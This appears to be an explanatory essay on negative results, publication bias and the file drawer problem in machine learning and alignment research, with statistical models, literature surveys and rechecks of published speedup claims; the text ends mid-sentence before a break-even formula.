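# Negative Results and the File Drawer in Machine Learning and Alignment Research

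## Negative results and the file drawer: definitions

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn tasks from examples. Its researchers try many methods that fail but publish few of the failures. Statisticians and psychologists have worried about the same habit in their own fields since the 1950s, and they call the unpublished results the file drawer. The habit also affects AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, because alignment researchers and funders choose what to pursue largely based on what others have reported.

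In the summer of 2019 Nick McGreivy, a doctoral student in plasma physics at Princeton, tried a widely cited neural-network method on some equations from his field. However he tuned it, he could not get a decent answer to one equation that standard numerical solvers handle routinely. A friend at another university told McGreivy that the method had failed for him too. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* (2025), McGreivy recalls that he presented his own result only as a poster at an obscure conference, so very few researchers heard about it.

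The method was the physics-informed neural network, or PINN, which represents the solution of an equation as a neural network and trains the network to satisfy the equation. By McGreivy's count the paper that introduced it has about 14,000 citations. Two years passed before anyone published a paper on how PINNs fail, and that paper has more than a thousand citations, which McGreivy takes as a sign that many others had run into the same trouble. (Citations are a loose measure of this, since people also cite a paper about failures when they propose a fix.)

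### What counts as a negative result

Scientists call a result positive or negative relative to a null hypothesis, the default claim that an experiment is designed to test. In *Position*, a paper that argues for publishing more failures, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) state the null hypothesis that most machine learning experiments leave unstated, which is that the method under test has no significant advantage in "predictive performance" over existing methods on some relevant set of problems. A result is negative when the experiment fails to reject that hypothesis.

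A new method that only ties with existing ones is a negative result under this definition. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) uses a narrower definition, counting a result as negative only if the conclusion of the paper introducing the method did not name it among the winners. The lowest grade of winner was for methods whose inventors said only that they performed about as well as the others. A tie can therefore count as negative in one study and positive in another, so any figure for how rarely researchers publish negative results depends on the definition used.

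The definition also makes it easy for a result to count as negative. A team that tests its method on two small datasets may fail to reject the null hypothesis only because the test was too weak to detect a real improvement. And "predictive performance" is too narrow for much alignment work, where the question may be whether a training technique makes a model more honest, or whether a tool helps people see what the model is computing. For that work, the definition has to include findings that an expected effect is absent.

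Karl and colleagues distinguish failures of new methods from failures of existing ones. A new-method negative is a negative result about a method that the researchers themselves propose. For example, a team might design an image classifier that labels no more pictures correctly than a standard network does. Published examples are scarce, largely because a new method that fails seldom becomes a paper. Karl and colleagues' closest example is a 2018 paper by Redmon and Farhadi on a system for detecting objects in images, which has a section on changes that did not help. Those changes were small, and the paper as a whole presented a success.

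An existing-method negative concerns a method that other people have already published and believe in. The best-known example is from 1994, when Bengio and colleagues analysed why recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, had trouble learning connections between distant steps. The training signal tends to shrink as it travels back through the sequence, until almost none of it reaches the early steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network in 1997 to get around this problem. McGreivy's experiments are also existing-method negatives, as is *Experience report of physics-informed neural networks in fluid simulations*, which describes a "not-so-successful" attempt to replace traditional fluid solvers with PINNs on two standard flow problems and was written to warn others.

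Karl and colleagues think that negative results about existing methods are better regarded, and published more often, than negative results about new ones. That seems right, if only because people want to know the limits of a well-known method, while few are interested to learn that a method they have never heard of doesn't work. If so, unpublished failures are disproportionately failures of researchers' own ideas.

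### The file drawer and its relatives

Sterling (1959), in *Publication Decisions and their Possible Effects on Inferences*, described how chance findings get published in fields that rely on tests of statistical significance. Researchers who find nothing significant do not publish, so others unknowingly repeat the experiment independently until one of them gets a significant result by chance and publishes it. Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, named the problem. In the extreme case he described, journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in file drawers at the lab. Because nobody can tell how many studies go unreported, Rosenthal calculated how many it would take to overturn a published conclusion.

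The file drawer is the set of finished but unpublished studies, most of them presumably negative. Because these studies are unpublished, readers don't know the denominator, which is the total number of attempts, published or not, against which they should compare the successes. Three papers reporting that a technique works are good evidence if three groups tried it, but rather poor evidence if forty did.

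The denominator is harder to guess in machine learning than in Rosenthal's account. In psychology, the filter is a significance threshold with a stated false-alarm rate. McGreivy points out that in his area of AI, the filter is whether a method beat the alternatives or did something new, which has no agreed error rate.

Publication bias is the tendency for a study's chance of publication to depend on its result. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, distinguish it from outcome reporting bias, in which researchers publish a study but omit or play down unfavorable results. They describe a reanalysis of a medical trial under eight definitions of "bleeding". The odds ratio, which compares the two groups and equals 1 when they do not differ, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94. Nobody showed that the original investigators chose their definition for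 the result it gave, but they plainly could have.

A machine learning team has at least as much freedom, since it chooses the datasets and the performance measure and decides how many training runs to average. Clinical researchers commonly register their planned outcomes before a trial starts, so a 2019 study cited by Prieto and colleagues could establish that a third of 389 trials had changed a main outcome between registration and publication. Machine learning researchers seldom register anything, so a reader usually has no earlier document to compare the paper with. The original PINN paper is a mild case. According to McGreivy, it noted that settings that gave impressive results on one equation could fail on another, but it showed no example of a failure.

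A baseline is the existing method against which researchers compare a new one. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) call a baseline weak when the comparison underestimates what the existing method can do. For programs that solve physical equations, they require researchers to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and to choose an existing method that is efficient for the problem. Accuracy matters because a numerical solver runs faster when its user accepts a rougher answer. A speed comparison that ignores accuracy can therefore make a solver on a coarse grid look orders of magnitude faster than the same solver on a fine one.

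Weak baselines can arise without bad faith. In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) list among the causes the choice of competing methods and researchers' greater skill at fixing bugs in some methods than in others. The method researchers know best is usually their own. However, McGreivy and Hakim found three papers that gave performance against a weaker baseline in the abstract, even though they gave it against a stronger one in the results section or the appendix.

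Unlike the file drawer, a weak baseline turns what would have been a negative result into a positive one that gets published, so searching all of the field's unpublished work would not uncover it.

### How a failure goes missing

Researchers often do not write up negative results. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, attributes this to the time writing takes away from other work, the few citations negative results attract, and funders' preference for good news. Earp and Wilkinson (2017), in *The publication symmetry test*, describe a vicious cycle in which researchers do not submit null findings because they believe leading journals would reject them, so journals continue to publish few.

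Those who do submit may find the belief was correct. In *Failure Is an Orphan (Let's Adopt)*, a 2010 column in a computational linguistics journal, Szpakowicz called a frank admission of inferior results "a kiss of death" in peer review, however original or honest the work. Szpakowicz wrote that reviewers wanted an improvement, "however minuscule".

Employers can also keep researchers from publishing negative results, since a company that has spent heavily to learn that an approach fails may not want to save its rivals the expense. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, lists intellectual property and competitive risk among the obstacles to publishing failures and concedes that the paper offers no solution to them.

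Failures can also go unreported when a project succeeds. If a team tries nine versions of an idea that fail and a tenth that works, the paper may describe only the tenth. Everything in the paper may be true, but readers can't tell how many versions the team tried.

What a later researcher can find depends on how the result went unpublished. A rejected paper may still be available as a manuscript on somebody's website. Researchers can learn about an experiment that nobody wrote up only through conversation, as McGreivy learned about his friend's, so they need to know whom to ask.

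### The idea or the implementation

Even a reported null finding is hard to interpret, because it may mean either that there is no effect or that the experiment was not good enough to show one. Earp and Wilkinson count this difficulty among the historical reasons journals rejected such papers.

In machine learning, a good idea can fail in an experiment for many reasons. The code may contain a bug that makes the method perform worse without crashing the program. The researchers may have chosen poor hyperparameters, the settings people fix before training begins, such as how large a step the program takes at each update. They may have tested the method on the wrong kind of problem. Or the idea may need a larger model or more data than the researchers had. Neural networks lost to simpler classifiers on many tasks until large datasets and fast chips arrived, so in 2005 many experiments would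 have supported the conclusion that the idea was bad.

Karl and colleagues reply that this objection applies to positive results too, because a small improvement may also come from one lucky setting or a convenient choice of datasets. This is a fair point about rigour, but it does not fully answer the objection, because negative claims are harder to establish. A researcher can show that a method can work with one honest configuration in which it does, but showing that it does not work takes a wide, carefully recorded search to make it believable that no reasonable configuration would have worked. Earp and Wilkinson concede a similar point about medicine, where a small sample can be enough to reveal a large benefit but far too small to rule out a modest one.

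Some evidence helps to separate a bad idea from a bad attempt. Researchers can run the same code on a problem where the method is known to succeed. They can also publish the code, which Karl and colleagues consider even more important for negative results than for positive ones, because readers need to see that a surprising failure does not come from poor implementation. Independent failures are also strong evidence. McGreivy was a student new to machine learning and had been stuck for a few weeks when he wrote to his friend. Until then, the most likely explanation was that he was doing something wrong. Learning that his friend had failed separately made that much less likely.

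Lee proposes a classification that fits this situation:

| Class | What happened | Lee's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methodological failure | The study itself was flawed | A sample too small to detect the effect; the wrong statistical test |
| Substantive null | A sound experiment found no effect | A large clinical trial in which the drug does nothing; a careful replication that fails |
| Ambiguous | Nobody can tell which of these it was | A reviewer cannot say whether the effect is absent or the execution was inadequate |

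Lee holds that a substantive null is almost always worth knowing about, but that a methodological failure is worth publishing only if the mistake is common enough for others to repeat it. The scheme is part of an argument about what language models could learn from records of failure, and Lee describes it as preliminary and untested. It is unclear whether two people would sort the same failures in the same way. The person who ran the experiment is usually best placed to classify the failure, but may be reluctant to label their own work a methodological failure.

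Most abandoned machine learning projects probably belong in the ambiguous class. A researcher who gets poor results for two weeks and moves on has not done the work needed to resolve the ambiguity, and has little reason to. Lee similarly notes that a preliminary computational experiment that never converged may reflect an implementation choice more than a scientific finding.

This affects research agendas, meaning lines of work that several people pursue over years because they expect a family of methods to succeed. After almost any single failure within an agenda, people can reply that the next version, or a bigger one, will do better, and sometimes they are right. A run of such failures would be much harder to explain away, but only for someone who could see all of them.

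### Where machine learning and alignment researchers publish

The main form of publication in machine learning is the conference paper, rather than the journal article as in most sciences. Authors submit by a fixed deadline, reviewers drawn largely from the other authors judge the submissions, and the organisers accept a minority. According to Lee, ICLR, one of the leading conferences, received roughly 7,000 submissions in 2024 and nearly 20,000 in 2026. Workshops, which are smaller meetings usually held alongside a conference, have lighter review, and a few specifically ask for negative results. Authors also post preprints, papers that have not been peer reviewed, on public servers, often before submitting them to a conference.

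Alignment researchers use all of these outlets and some less formal ones. OpenAI says its alignment work aims for systems that follow human intent even under adversarial conditions, avoid catastrophic behaviour and remain controllable. Researchers in the field often post their results on LessWrong, a discussion site, or on the more specialised Alignment Forum. The large AI companies also run research blogs, such as Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. In *Hello World*, the opening post of a similar blog, OpenAI compares the blog to a lab notebook and promises work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published".

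These outlets ought to favour negative results, since a post takes less time to write than a paper and no reviewer can reject it for failing to beat the state of the art, but their work is checked less carefully. The founders of a planned alignment journal complain in *an alignment journal features and policies* that a few forum posts and preprints attract deep scrutiny, while all but the most popular work often goes without thorough expert review. This is a serious drawback for a negative result, because expert review is one of the few ways to find out whether the fault lay in the idea or in the code. Companies also still control what appears on their own blogs.

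Informal publication also makes negative results harder to count. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research on AI safety, acknowledges that it leaves out preprints and discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Someone who searched for negative results in alignment the same way would miss any reported only in forum posts, and might wrongly assume they were in the file drawer.

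## How selective publication misleads a reader: statistical models

Boulesteix and colleagues found no negative results among 43 papers on new classification methods, and they describe a hypothetical scenario that could produce such a literature. Ten teams have the same promising idea, which does not work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth gets a false positive, in which the new method significantly beats existing ones by chance. The tenth adjusts the method until it wins on the datasets the team happens to use. The ninth and tenth teams publish, so a reader finds two papers from separate groups reporting the same success. Boulesteix and colleagues call the scenario a caricature but expect that milder versions happen. They could not cite a real case because such stories mostly go unpublished.

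### The missing denominator

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how far wrong the reader could go. Suppose that before reading anything, the reader gives a technique a 30% chance of working. If it works, each trial has an 80% chance of success. If it does not, each trial still has a 10% chance of success, through luck or error. The reader then finds two published successes.

To update by Bayes's rule, the reader multiplies the starting probability of each possibility (the technique works, or it does not) by the probability of the results if that possibility is true, then divides the product for "it works" by the sum of both products. If only two teams tried, the product is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.192 for "it works" and 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.007 for "it does not". The probability that the technique works is then 0.192 / (0.192 + 0.007), or about 96%.

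If other teams tried and failed, each failure adds a factor of 0.2 to the first product and 0.9 to the second:

| Unpublished failures | Technique works | Technique does not work | Probability that it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.192 | 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.007 | 96% |
| 2 | 0.192 × 0.2² = 0.00768 | 0.007 × 0.9² = 0.00567 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.192 × 0.2³ = 0.00154 | 0.007 × 0.9³ = 0.00510 | 23% |
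| 8 | 0.192 × 0.2⁸ = 0.0000005 | 0.007 × 0.9⁸ = 0.00301 | 0.02% |

(The results could have arrived in several orders, but the number of orders is the same in both columns, so it cancels out.) The last row has as many failures as the ten-team scenario.

Each success multiplies the odds that the technique works by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each failure divides them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Two successes therefore multiply the odds by 64, but three failures divide them by about 91, which more than cancels the successes.

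The two published papers are identical in every row. A reader could check every line of both and still not know whether to believe 96% or 23%, because neither reports the number of attempts. A reader who initially thought two, four and five attempts equally likely would arrive at about 73%, and learning the true number could raise or lower that substantially. Anyone judging an alignment method such as the sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active features) from its published successes has the same problem.

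Medicine has partial counts of unpublished studies. *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* (Boccia, La Torre and colleagues, 2007) reports that 20% of trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health were still unpublished several years after they finished. Researchers could calculate this because the funder had a list of the trials, but most machine learning experiments don't appear on any list.

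### Trials that share code, data or models

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that once you know whether the technique works, one team's result gives you no further information about another's. This assumption is frequently wrong in machine learning, because teams often download the same code, use the same benchmark and start from the same pretrained model.

If the second successful team reran the first team's code, and that code contained a mistake that made the technique look better than it is, the second success was nearly guaranteed and the two papers count as one trial. With no hidden failures, the probability that the technique works then falls from 96% to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. With three independent hidden failures, it falls from 23% to about 4%.

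Dependence between attempts can also raise the probability that the technique works. If the three teams that failed all used the same broken implementation, their failures count as one, and the probability rises from 23% to about 86%. So the reader needs to know what the attempts had in common as well as how many there were. Most real cases lie between full independence and full duplication. To handle those, the reader would need to know how much more likely a second success becomes after a first one when the technique is useless, and papers rarely give any basis for estimating that.

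Unreported attempts can also accumulate inside a single team. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu et al., 2019) describes "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks. A supervisor assigns several students to vary a network's design and settings by trial and error. The students keep whatever improves the score until they have something publishable, then construct an explanation for it. If a useless technique has a 0.1 chance of success each time, ten independent variants give it a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Such a success multiplies the odds that the technique works by about 1.5 instead of 8, so it should move the reader from 30% to only about 40%. Variants of one method tend to succeed or fail together, so the true chance is probably below 65%, but it is still well above 10%. The tenth team in the scenario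 is doing something like this, and a reader counting papers would count its work as one attempt.

### How many hidden failures would it take?

Rosenthal's fail-safe N is the number of hidden null results that would overturn a published conclusion. The calculation starts from each study's Z value, the number of standard errors by which its result exceeds zero. A Z above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

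To combine k studies, add up their Z values and divide by the square root of k. Now suppose there are N more studies in file drawers, and that their Z values average zero. They add nothing to the sum, but the divisor becomes the square root of k + N. Setting the combined value equal to 1.645 and solving for N gives

fail-safe N = (sum of Z)² / 2.706 − k,

where 2.706 is 1.645 squared. Take five published studies with Z values of 2.0, 2.3, 1.8, 2.6 and 2.1. The sum is 10.8, its square is 116.64, and dividing by 2.706 gives 43.1. Subtracting the five published studies leaves about 38. Rosenthal suggested treating a finding as safe if the number exceeded 5k + 10, which is 35 here, so this one would just pass.

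The weak point is the assumption that the hidden studies average a Z of zero. Suppose the technique has no effect and researchers publish only the top 5% of results. All the Z values average zero, so the unpublished 95% must average below zero, about −0.11. Then about 22 hidden studies, not 38, would be enough to make the combined result nonsignificant. The problem is probably worse in machine learning, because a hastily built new method often performs worse than a well-tuned existing one. If the hidden trials averaged a Z of −0.5, ten would be enough.

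The formula can also underestimate the fail-safe number. This happens when the technique has a small real benefit that the hidden trials were too small to detect, because their Z values then average more than zero. In practice, the formula is hard to apply to machine learning papers, which often report a single benchmark score and no Z value.

### How false claims become accepted as fact

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a community that tests one claim repeatedly. Researchers publish every positive result but only some negative ones. After each paper, readers update their belief in the claim by Bayes's rule, as though researchers published every result. Testing stops when belief rises above an upper threshold and the community accepts the claim as fact ("canonizes" it), or when belief falls below a lower threshold and the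 community rejects it.

The result depends mostly on whether the average new paper raises or lowers the reader's belief that the technique works. In the earlier illustrative example, suppose the technique does not work and researchers publish one failure in ten. Out of every 100 trials, they publish all 10 successes and 9 of the 90 failures. A positive paper multiplies the reader's odds by 8 and a negative one divides them by only 4.5, so the odds keep rising and more research makes the community more confident of something false.

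In the equations of Nissen and colleagues, this drift reverses when researchers publish enough of their negative results. Write α for the false positive rate (0.1 in the example) and β for the false negative rate (0.2). The average paper on a false claim leaves belief unchanged when the share of negatives published, relative to positives, is

α × ln((1 − β)/α) / [(1 − α) × ln((1 − α)/β)].

The break-even point is about 15% for the illustrative numbers, about 9% with the conventional α of 0.05 and β of 0.2, and about 29% with α at 0.25. A community needs to be some way above this point to be safe, because an unlucky run of early papers can still lead it to accept a false claim. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.4, for instance, the break-even point is about 15%, but Nissen and colleagues find that a false claim is likely to be accepted unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published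 as positive ones.

Demanding stronger evidence does not fix this. If the average paper pushes belief in the wrong direction, a higher threshold lets more papers push it that way before the community reaches a conclusion. In one setting of the model, with α at 0.25 and researchers publishing fewer than about 30% of negative results, stricter standards made the community more likely to accept a false claim. The starting belief made little difference in most settings. True claims did well under almost all conditions, since publication bias helps them too.

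The model also covers researchers whose real false positive rate is higher than the one they report, such as the team that tries ten variants. If readers assume 0.05 and the true rate is 0.25, the break-even share rises from about 9% to about 59%. Nissen and colleagues found that under these conditions some false claims became accepted even when researchers published every negative result. Publishing more failures would therefore help less in a field where teams do a lot of unreported tuning.

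The best evidence of how close real fields are to these thresholds comes from medicine, where regulators hold records of trials that never reached a journal. Nissen and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers published 37 of 38 positive studies as positive but only 3 of 24 negative studies as negative, so negative studies appeared as negative at slightly more than a tenth of the rate at which positive ones appeared as positive. That is about the break-even point for a field with good experiments and below it for a field with poor ones. Researchers presented another five negative studies as positive, which is worse than not publishing them.

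Negative results may become easier to publish as a claim becomes more popular, because a failure is then surprising. When Nissen and colleagues included this effect in their model, the community accepted far fewer false claims, though still some. As an example, they cite a hypothesis in evolutionary biology linking bodily symmetry to attractiveness and mating success. The first papers all reported strong associations, and papers finding none became common only later. The physics-informed neural networks that frustrated McGreivy may be a similar case.

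The model is probably too pessimistic in some respects, because real researchers get bored and abandon claims without settling them, and a false fact eventually conflicts with other things people know. Nissen and colleagues intend the model for modest claims that one or two dozen studies would settle, such as "this method beats that baseline." It doesn't fit a claim like "this research agenda will make AI systems safer," because nobody tests that with repeated yes-or-no experiments.

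Machine learning is in one respect worse off than fields where an effect could go in either direction. In those fields, chance findings point both ways, and someone who pools the papers will notice the contradiction. When the only interesting result is that the new method won, the false positives all point the same way, so pooling the papers reveals no contradiction.

### Should researchers publish everything?

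De Winter and Happee (2013) argued in *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* that researchers need not publish every result, although these models seem to imply that they should. They simulated many labs measuring the same effect, with a true size of 0.3 standard deviations and 50 participants per study. They compared a policy of publishing everything with one of publishing a result only if it differed significantly from the average of all papers published so far, which started at zero.

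Selective publication gave a more accurate average for the same number of papers. Across 5,000 runs, the average of 40 selected papers was typically off by 0.0170, against 0.0222 for 40 unselected ones, and the labs that published everything needed 68 papers to match the selective policy. The selected papers were individually erratic, with early ones overshooting and later ones correcting, but each carried more information. De Winter and Happee compare the process to adjusting a shower tap, which it makes sense to turn further when the water is further from the right temperature. They argue that papers are the right thing to count because reviewers and readers have limited time.

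However, the labs ran an average of 704 studies to produce those 40 papers. If they had published all 704, the typical error would have been 0.0053. The result also depends on the labs comparing each finding with the current consensus. When they instead published whatever differed significantly from zero, the estimate settled about 0.10 too high. De Winter and Happee accept that many fields do not correct themselves as their simulation requires, so they "do not encourage selective publication".

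The usual practice in machine learning looks more like the version that went wrong. Reviewers want a new method to beat the best existing one, so they let surprising results through only when those results favor the new method. The consensus rule would instead strongly favor a careful study showing that a celebrated method does nothing.

Van Assen, van Aert and colleagues (2014), in *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing*, reran the simulation and raised two objections. First, a real reader sees only one set of papers, not 5,000 runs, and has to judge its reliability from the papers themselves. Selected papers disagree with each other more than they should, so the reader's standard error, the estimated uncertainty of the average, was 0.051 under the selective policy and 0.023 when labs published everything. Second, the selective policy takes the time and money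 of 704 studies to produce 40 papers.

I find the second objection more persuasive than the first. The selective average was closer to the truth per paper, even if a reader could not have known that. But it is hard to justify running so many studies that stay hidden, and their number grows when there is no effect to find. Van Assen and colleagues simulated an effect of zero, with researchers stopping once they could rule out even a small benefit. Labs that published everything stopped after about four studies on average, while labs that published selectively ran about 114 and published about eight of them.

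So the answer depends partly on whether papers or experiments are the scarcer resource. Machine learning conferences are short of reviewers, but training runs can be expensive. Karl and colleagues complain that researchers waste computing resources on things others have already tried, and they compare the field to a learning algorithm that receives no negative feedback.

Nissen and colleagues found no advantage in withholding results at any setting of their model. They reason that anyone who does find one must be assuming, openly or not, that publishing or reading papers takes resources. They also object that a 2015 model by McElreath and Smaldino assumes readers look only at the number of positive papers minus the number of negative ones. One negative paper alone scores −1, and so do three positives with four negatives. With the illustrative numbers used above, the first record should leave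 a reader about 9% confident that the claim is true, and the second about 35%. Withholding some negative results can help readers who ignore that difference, but it would be better for them to use both counts.

Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, approach the matter as economists. They agree that publishing all results, or better still all the raw data, would be ideal if it were free. They assume instead that each publication has a cost, which could be the attention it takes from other papers, and that results matter because people act on them. A result that would not change what anyone does is then not worth the cost. In their basic case, where people choose an action to match their best estimate, the journal should publish when

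|X − μ| ≥ (1 + S²/σ²) × √c.

X is the study's estimate, S is its standard error, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of what people believed beforehand, and c is the cost of publishing. If people expected zero with a standard deviation of 1 and the cost is 0.25, a study with a standard error of 1 needs an estimate at least 1 away from zero to be published. A more precise study, with a standard error of 0.5, needs an estimate at least 0.625 away.

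Whether a finding is worth publishing depends on how it compares with what people expected, so a finding of no effect can be well worth publishing if everybody expected a large one. This fits the better reputation of negative results about established methods. When Frankel and Kasy add a later round of evidence to their model, they find a second reason to publish precise null results, which is that they make people less likely to be misled by a noisy study later.

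Ordinary statistical methods are no longer valid under their rule. Frankel and Kasy prove that published estimates are unbiased only if the decision to publish ignores the result, though it may still depend on the study's precision. Frankel summed up the message to reformers for the American Economic Association as "we have to be careful here". Kasy (2021), in *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, considers splitting the publication system by function, since the goal behind the rule conflicts with the goal of unbiased estimates.

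How the rule applies to a failed new method depends on whose actions count. An engineer who has never heard of the method will go on ignoring it whether or not its failure is published. But the ten teams in the scenario would have tried the idea by default. If the first team had published its failure, some of the other nine might have done something else, and the result would not have been null in Frankel and Kasy's sense.

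Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2021), in *Negative results in science*, model two researchers competing over the same project, which is either good or bad. A researcher who waits may run into a failure, which happens only if the project is bad, and then quits. The first to commit takes the whole reward if the project is good, and pays the cost either way.

If failures are private, a researcher whose rival has not yet committed can't tell whether the rival has given up. Being first may therefore be a sign that the project is bad, which economists call the winner's curse, so both researchers wait longer and gather more evidence. If failures are public, they don't have this worry and commit sooner. The race cancels the benefit of the extra information, and expected profit is zero in both cases. In the 2021 version, Bobtcheff and colleagues concluded that a funder who particularly dislikes wasted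 investment might prefer failures to stay private, at least when competition is severe.

They later changed this conclusion. In the revised paper, *Information disclosure in preemption races* (2025), disclosure does not affect welfare when the competitors are alike and the winner takes everything. When competitors differ in how much they disclose, the more secretive one has an advantage, and policies that push everyone to disclose more can backfire. Both versions recommend addressing winner-take-all rewards before transparency.

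I doubt this is a strong argument against publishing failures in machine learning. Researchers in the model learn about the project without spending time or money, so the model leaves out the resources spent repeating other people's failed experiments, which is the main complaint about unpublished failures. It also treats every failure as conclusive, whereas most failures in machine learning are ambiguous. The field isn't strictly winner-take-all either. Karl and colleagues mention GoogLeNet and VGG, two image-recognition networks that separate groups developed in parallel, and both groups published.

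Boulesteix and colleagues concede that most researchers, themselves included, have more disappointing ideas than good ones, and that publishing all of them would be impossible and dull. A failure is most useful when other people are likely to have the same idea, but reviewers would have to guess how likely that is. As a compromise, Boulesteix and colleagues suggest reporting negative findings inside large comparison studies, which readers tend to consult and cite anyway, instead of giving each failure its own paper.

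## What published machine learning papers report, and what rechecks find

Researchers who only compare existing methods have no method of their own to promote, so one would expect them to report more disappointing results than researchers who introduce one. Boulesteix and colleagues found this pattern in their survey of papers on supervised classification, in which a program learns from labeled examples how to sort new cases into categories. They picked out the papers by title from 5,100 articles published between 2010 and 2012 in seven journals covering machine learning, computational statistics and bioinformatics. Of the 59 papers they kept, 55 compared two or more methods on real data. Forty-three of these introduced a method, and none reported a negative result. The other 12 only compared existing methods, and five of them named no clear winner.

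In the other 43 papers, roughly a third of the inventors claimed that their method was generally more accurate. Another third claimed similar accuracy plus some other advantage, such as a shorter computing time. The rest said only that their method performed about as well as the others. Under Karl and colleagues' definition, this last group, perhaps 14 papers, would count as negative. The journals were evidently willing to publish such results, but none of the 43 papers reported that the inventors' method performed worse than the others.

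If 7% of new-method papers in these journals reported a loss, a random sample of 43 would contain none about 4% of the time, so the true share was probably below 7%. However, the sample was not random. Boulesteix and colleagues chose journals and a topic they knew well, and left out conferences, where most machine learning research appears. They also accepted each paper's conclusion without checking whether the numbers supported it. The typical comparison used only five datasets, which they considered too few.

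A decade later, McGreivy and Hakim counted results in a different area, the use of machine learning to solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity vary over space and time. Standard numerical solvers already handle most of these equations well, so the main advantage a neural network can offer is speed. McGreivy and Hakim searched for every article available by April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared the method's speed, or some proxy for speed, with that of a standard solver. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed that their method beat the standard solver, 4 reported that it did worse, and 2 reported similar or mixed performance.

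McGreivy and Hakim also read the abstracts of 400 papers that cited a well-known article on speeding up fluid simulations with machine learning. Of these abstracts, 232 mentioned positive or negative results. Among those, 220 (95%) had only positive results, 12 had mixed results, and none had only negative results. McGreivy and Hakim call the 95% share unusually high compared with other fields of science. The sample may be somewhat biased toward positive results, since people who cite a prominent success are probably more likely to be enthusiastic about the approach.

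A literature that looks 93% positive can come from research that succeeds much less often. Only 61% of the registered antidepressant studies discussed earlier were positive, but journals presented 93% of those they published as positive, the same share as McGreivy and Hakim's 76 out of 82.

Machine learning has no such register, but one could ask researchers what they left unpublished. In 2015 a few statisticians did this for one question about random forests, which make predictions by combining many decision trees. Researchers often mentioned using a forest's output to find pairs of variables that interact, but relatively few had published evidence that it worked. The statisticians emailed 67 people who might have tried and got 28 replies, 24 of which answered at least one question. They published no count of failures and mostly learned why counting them is hard. Some researchers stop after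 a few bad results, leaving no finished study to count. A negative finding may also appear as a paragraph in a paper about something else, and it is unclear whether that counts as published.

### Rerunning comparisons with stronger baselines

McGreivy and Hakim checked whether each of the 76 winning papers followed the two rules for a fair comparison described earlier, which are to compare at equal accuracy or equal running time and to compare against an efficient solver. Sixty papers (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 passed, and two were doubtful. The papers that passed tended to claim smaller improvements, so a very large speedup in this literature is a reason for suspicion.

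These ratings are the judgments of two people, McGreivy and Hakim, one of whom had already had a bad experience in the field. But they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure, and they emailed every paper's authors to invite corrections. They received fifteen replies, covering 23 papers. Seven agreed and six disagreed, and the two changed six of their 76 ratings as a result.

They then reran ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline:

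| Equation | Citations (July 2023) | Published result for machine learning | Result against the stronger baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navier–Stokes, 2D | 941 | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Advection, 1D | 911 | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Navier–Stokes, 2D | 429 | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Burgers', 1D | 382 | Needs 4–8 times fewer numbers to represent the solution | Needs 2–4 times fewer |
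| Burgers', 1D | 230 | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Navier–Stokes, 2D | 124 | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Poisson, 2D | 101 | Faster | 1,000 times slower |
| Burgers' and wave, 1D | 87 | Much faster | 1,000 times slower |
| Burgers', 1D | 12 | 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
| Poisson, 2D | 2 | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

The standard solver won seven of the ten. In the other three the network kept an advantage, but a smaller one.

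One reported speedup reversed on the advection equation, which describes something being carried along by a flow. The neural network was 24 times faster than the original baseline, a solver that used a grid of 100 by 100 points and took 9 milliseconds. McGreivy and Hakim used a solver that fits a quadratic curve inside each grid cell, so 13 cells were enough for similar accuracy. It took 0.06 milliseconds on a laptop, 150 times faster than the original baseline.

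Even the advantages that remain after a recheck may be overstated. In the first row of the table, the network ran on a GPU, while the stronger baseline ran on a laptop CPU.

McGreivy and Hakim did not pick the ten papers at random. They mostly chose highly cited work on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, which were practical to reproduce, so their result doesn't show that 70% of all 76 claims would reverse. But these were the papers that other researchers were most likely to rely on.

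The team behind one of the ten, the 80-fold speedup, later tested a similar approach against a much faster kind of solver, found that the solver performed better, and published the result. Their paper is one of the 4 among the 82 that report a loss, and it is a rare and encouraging example of inventors publishing a negative result about their own line of work.

A weak baseline also distorts the estimate of whether a network is worth training at all. A network has up-front costs, since someone has to generate training data with a standard solver and then train the network. McGreivy and Hakim recommend working out how many times people must use it before it pays for itself. If the up-front cost is C, the standard solver takes time t for one solution, and the network is s times faster, the break-even number of uses is

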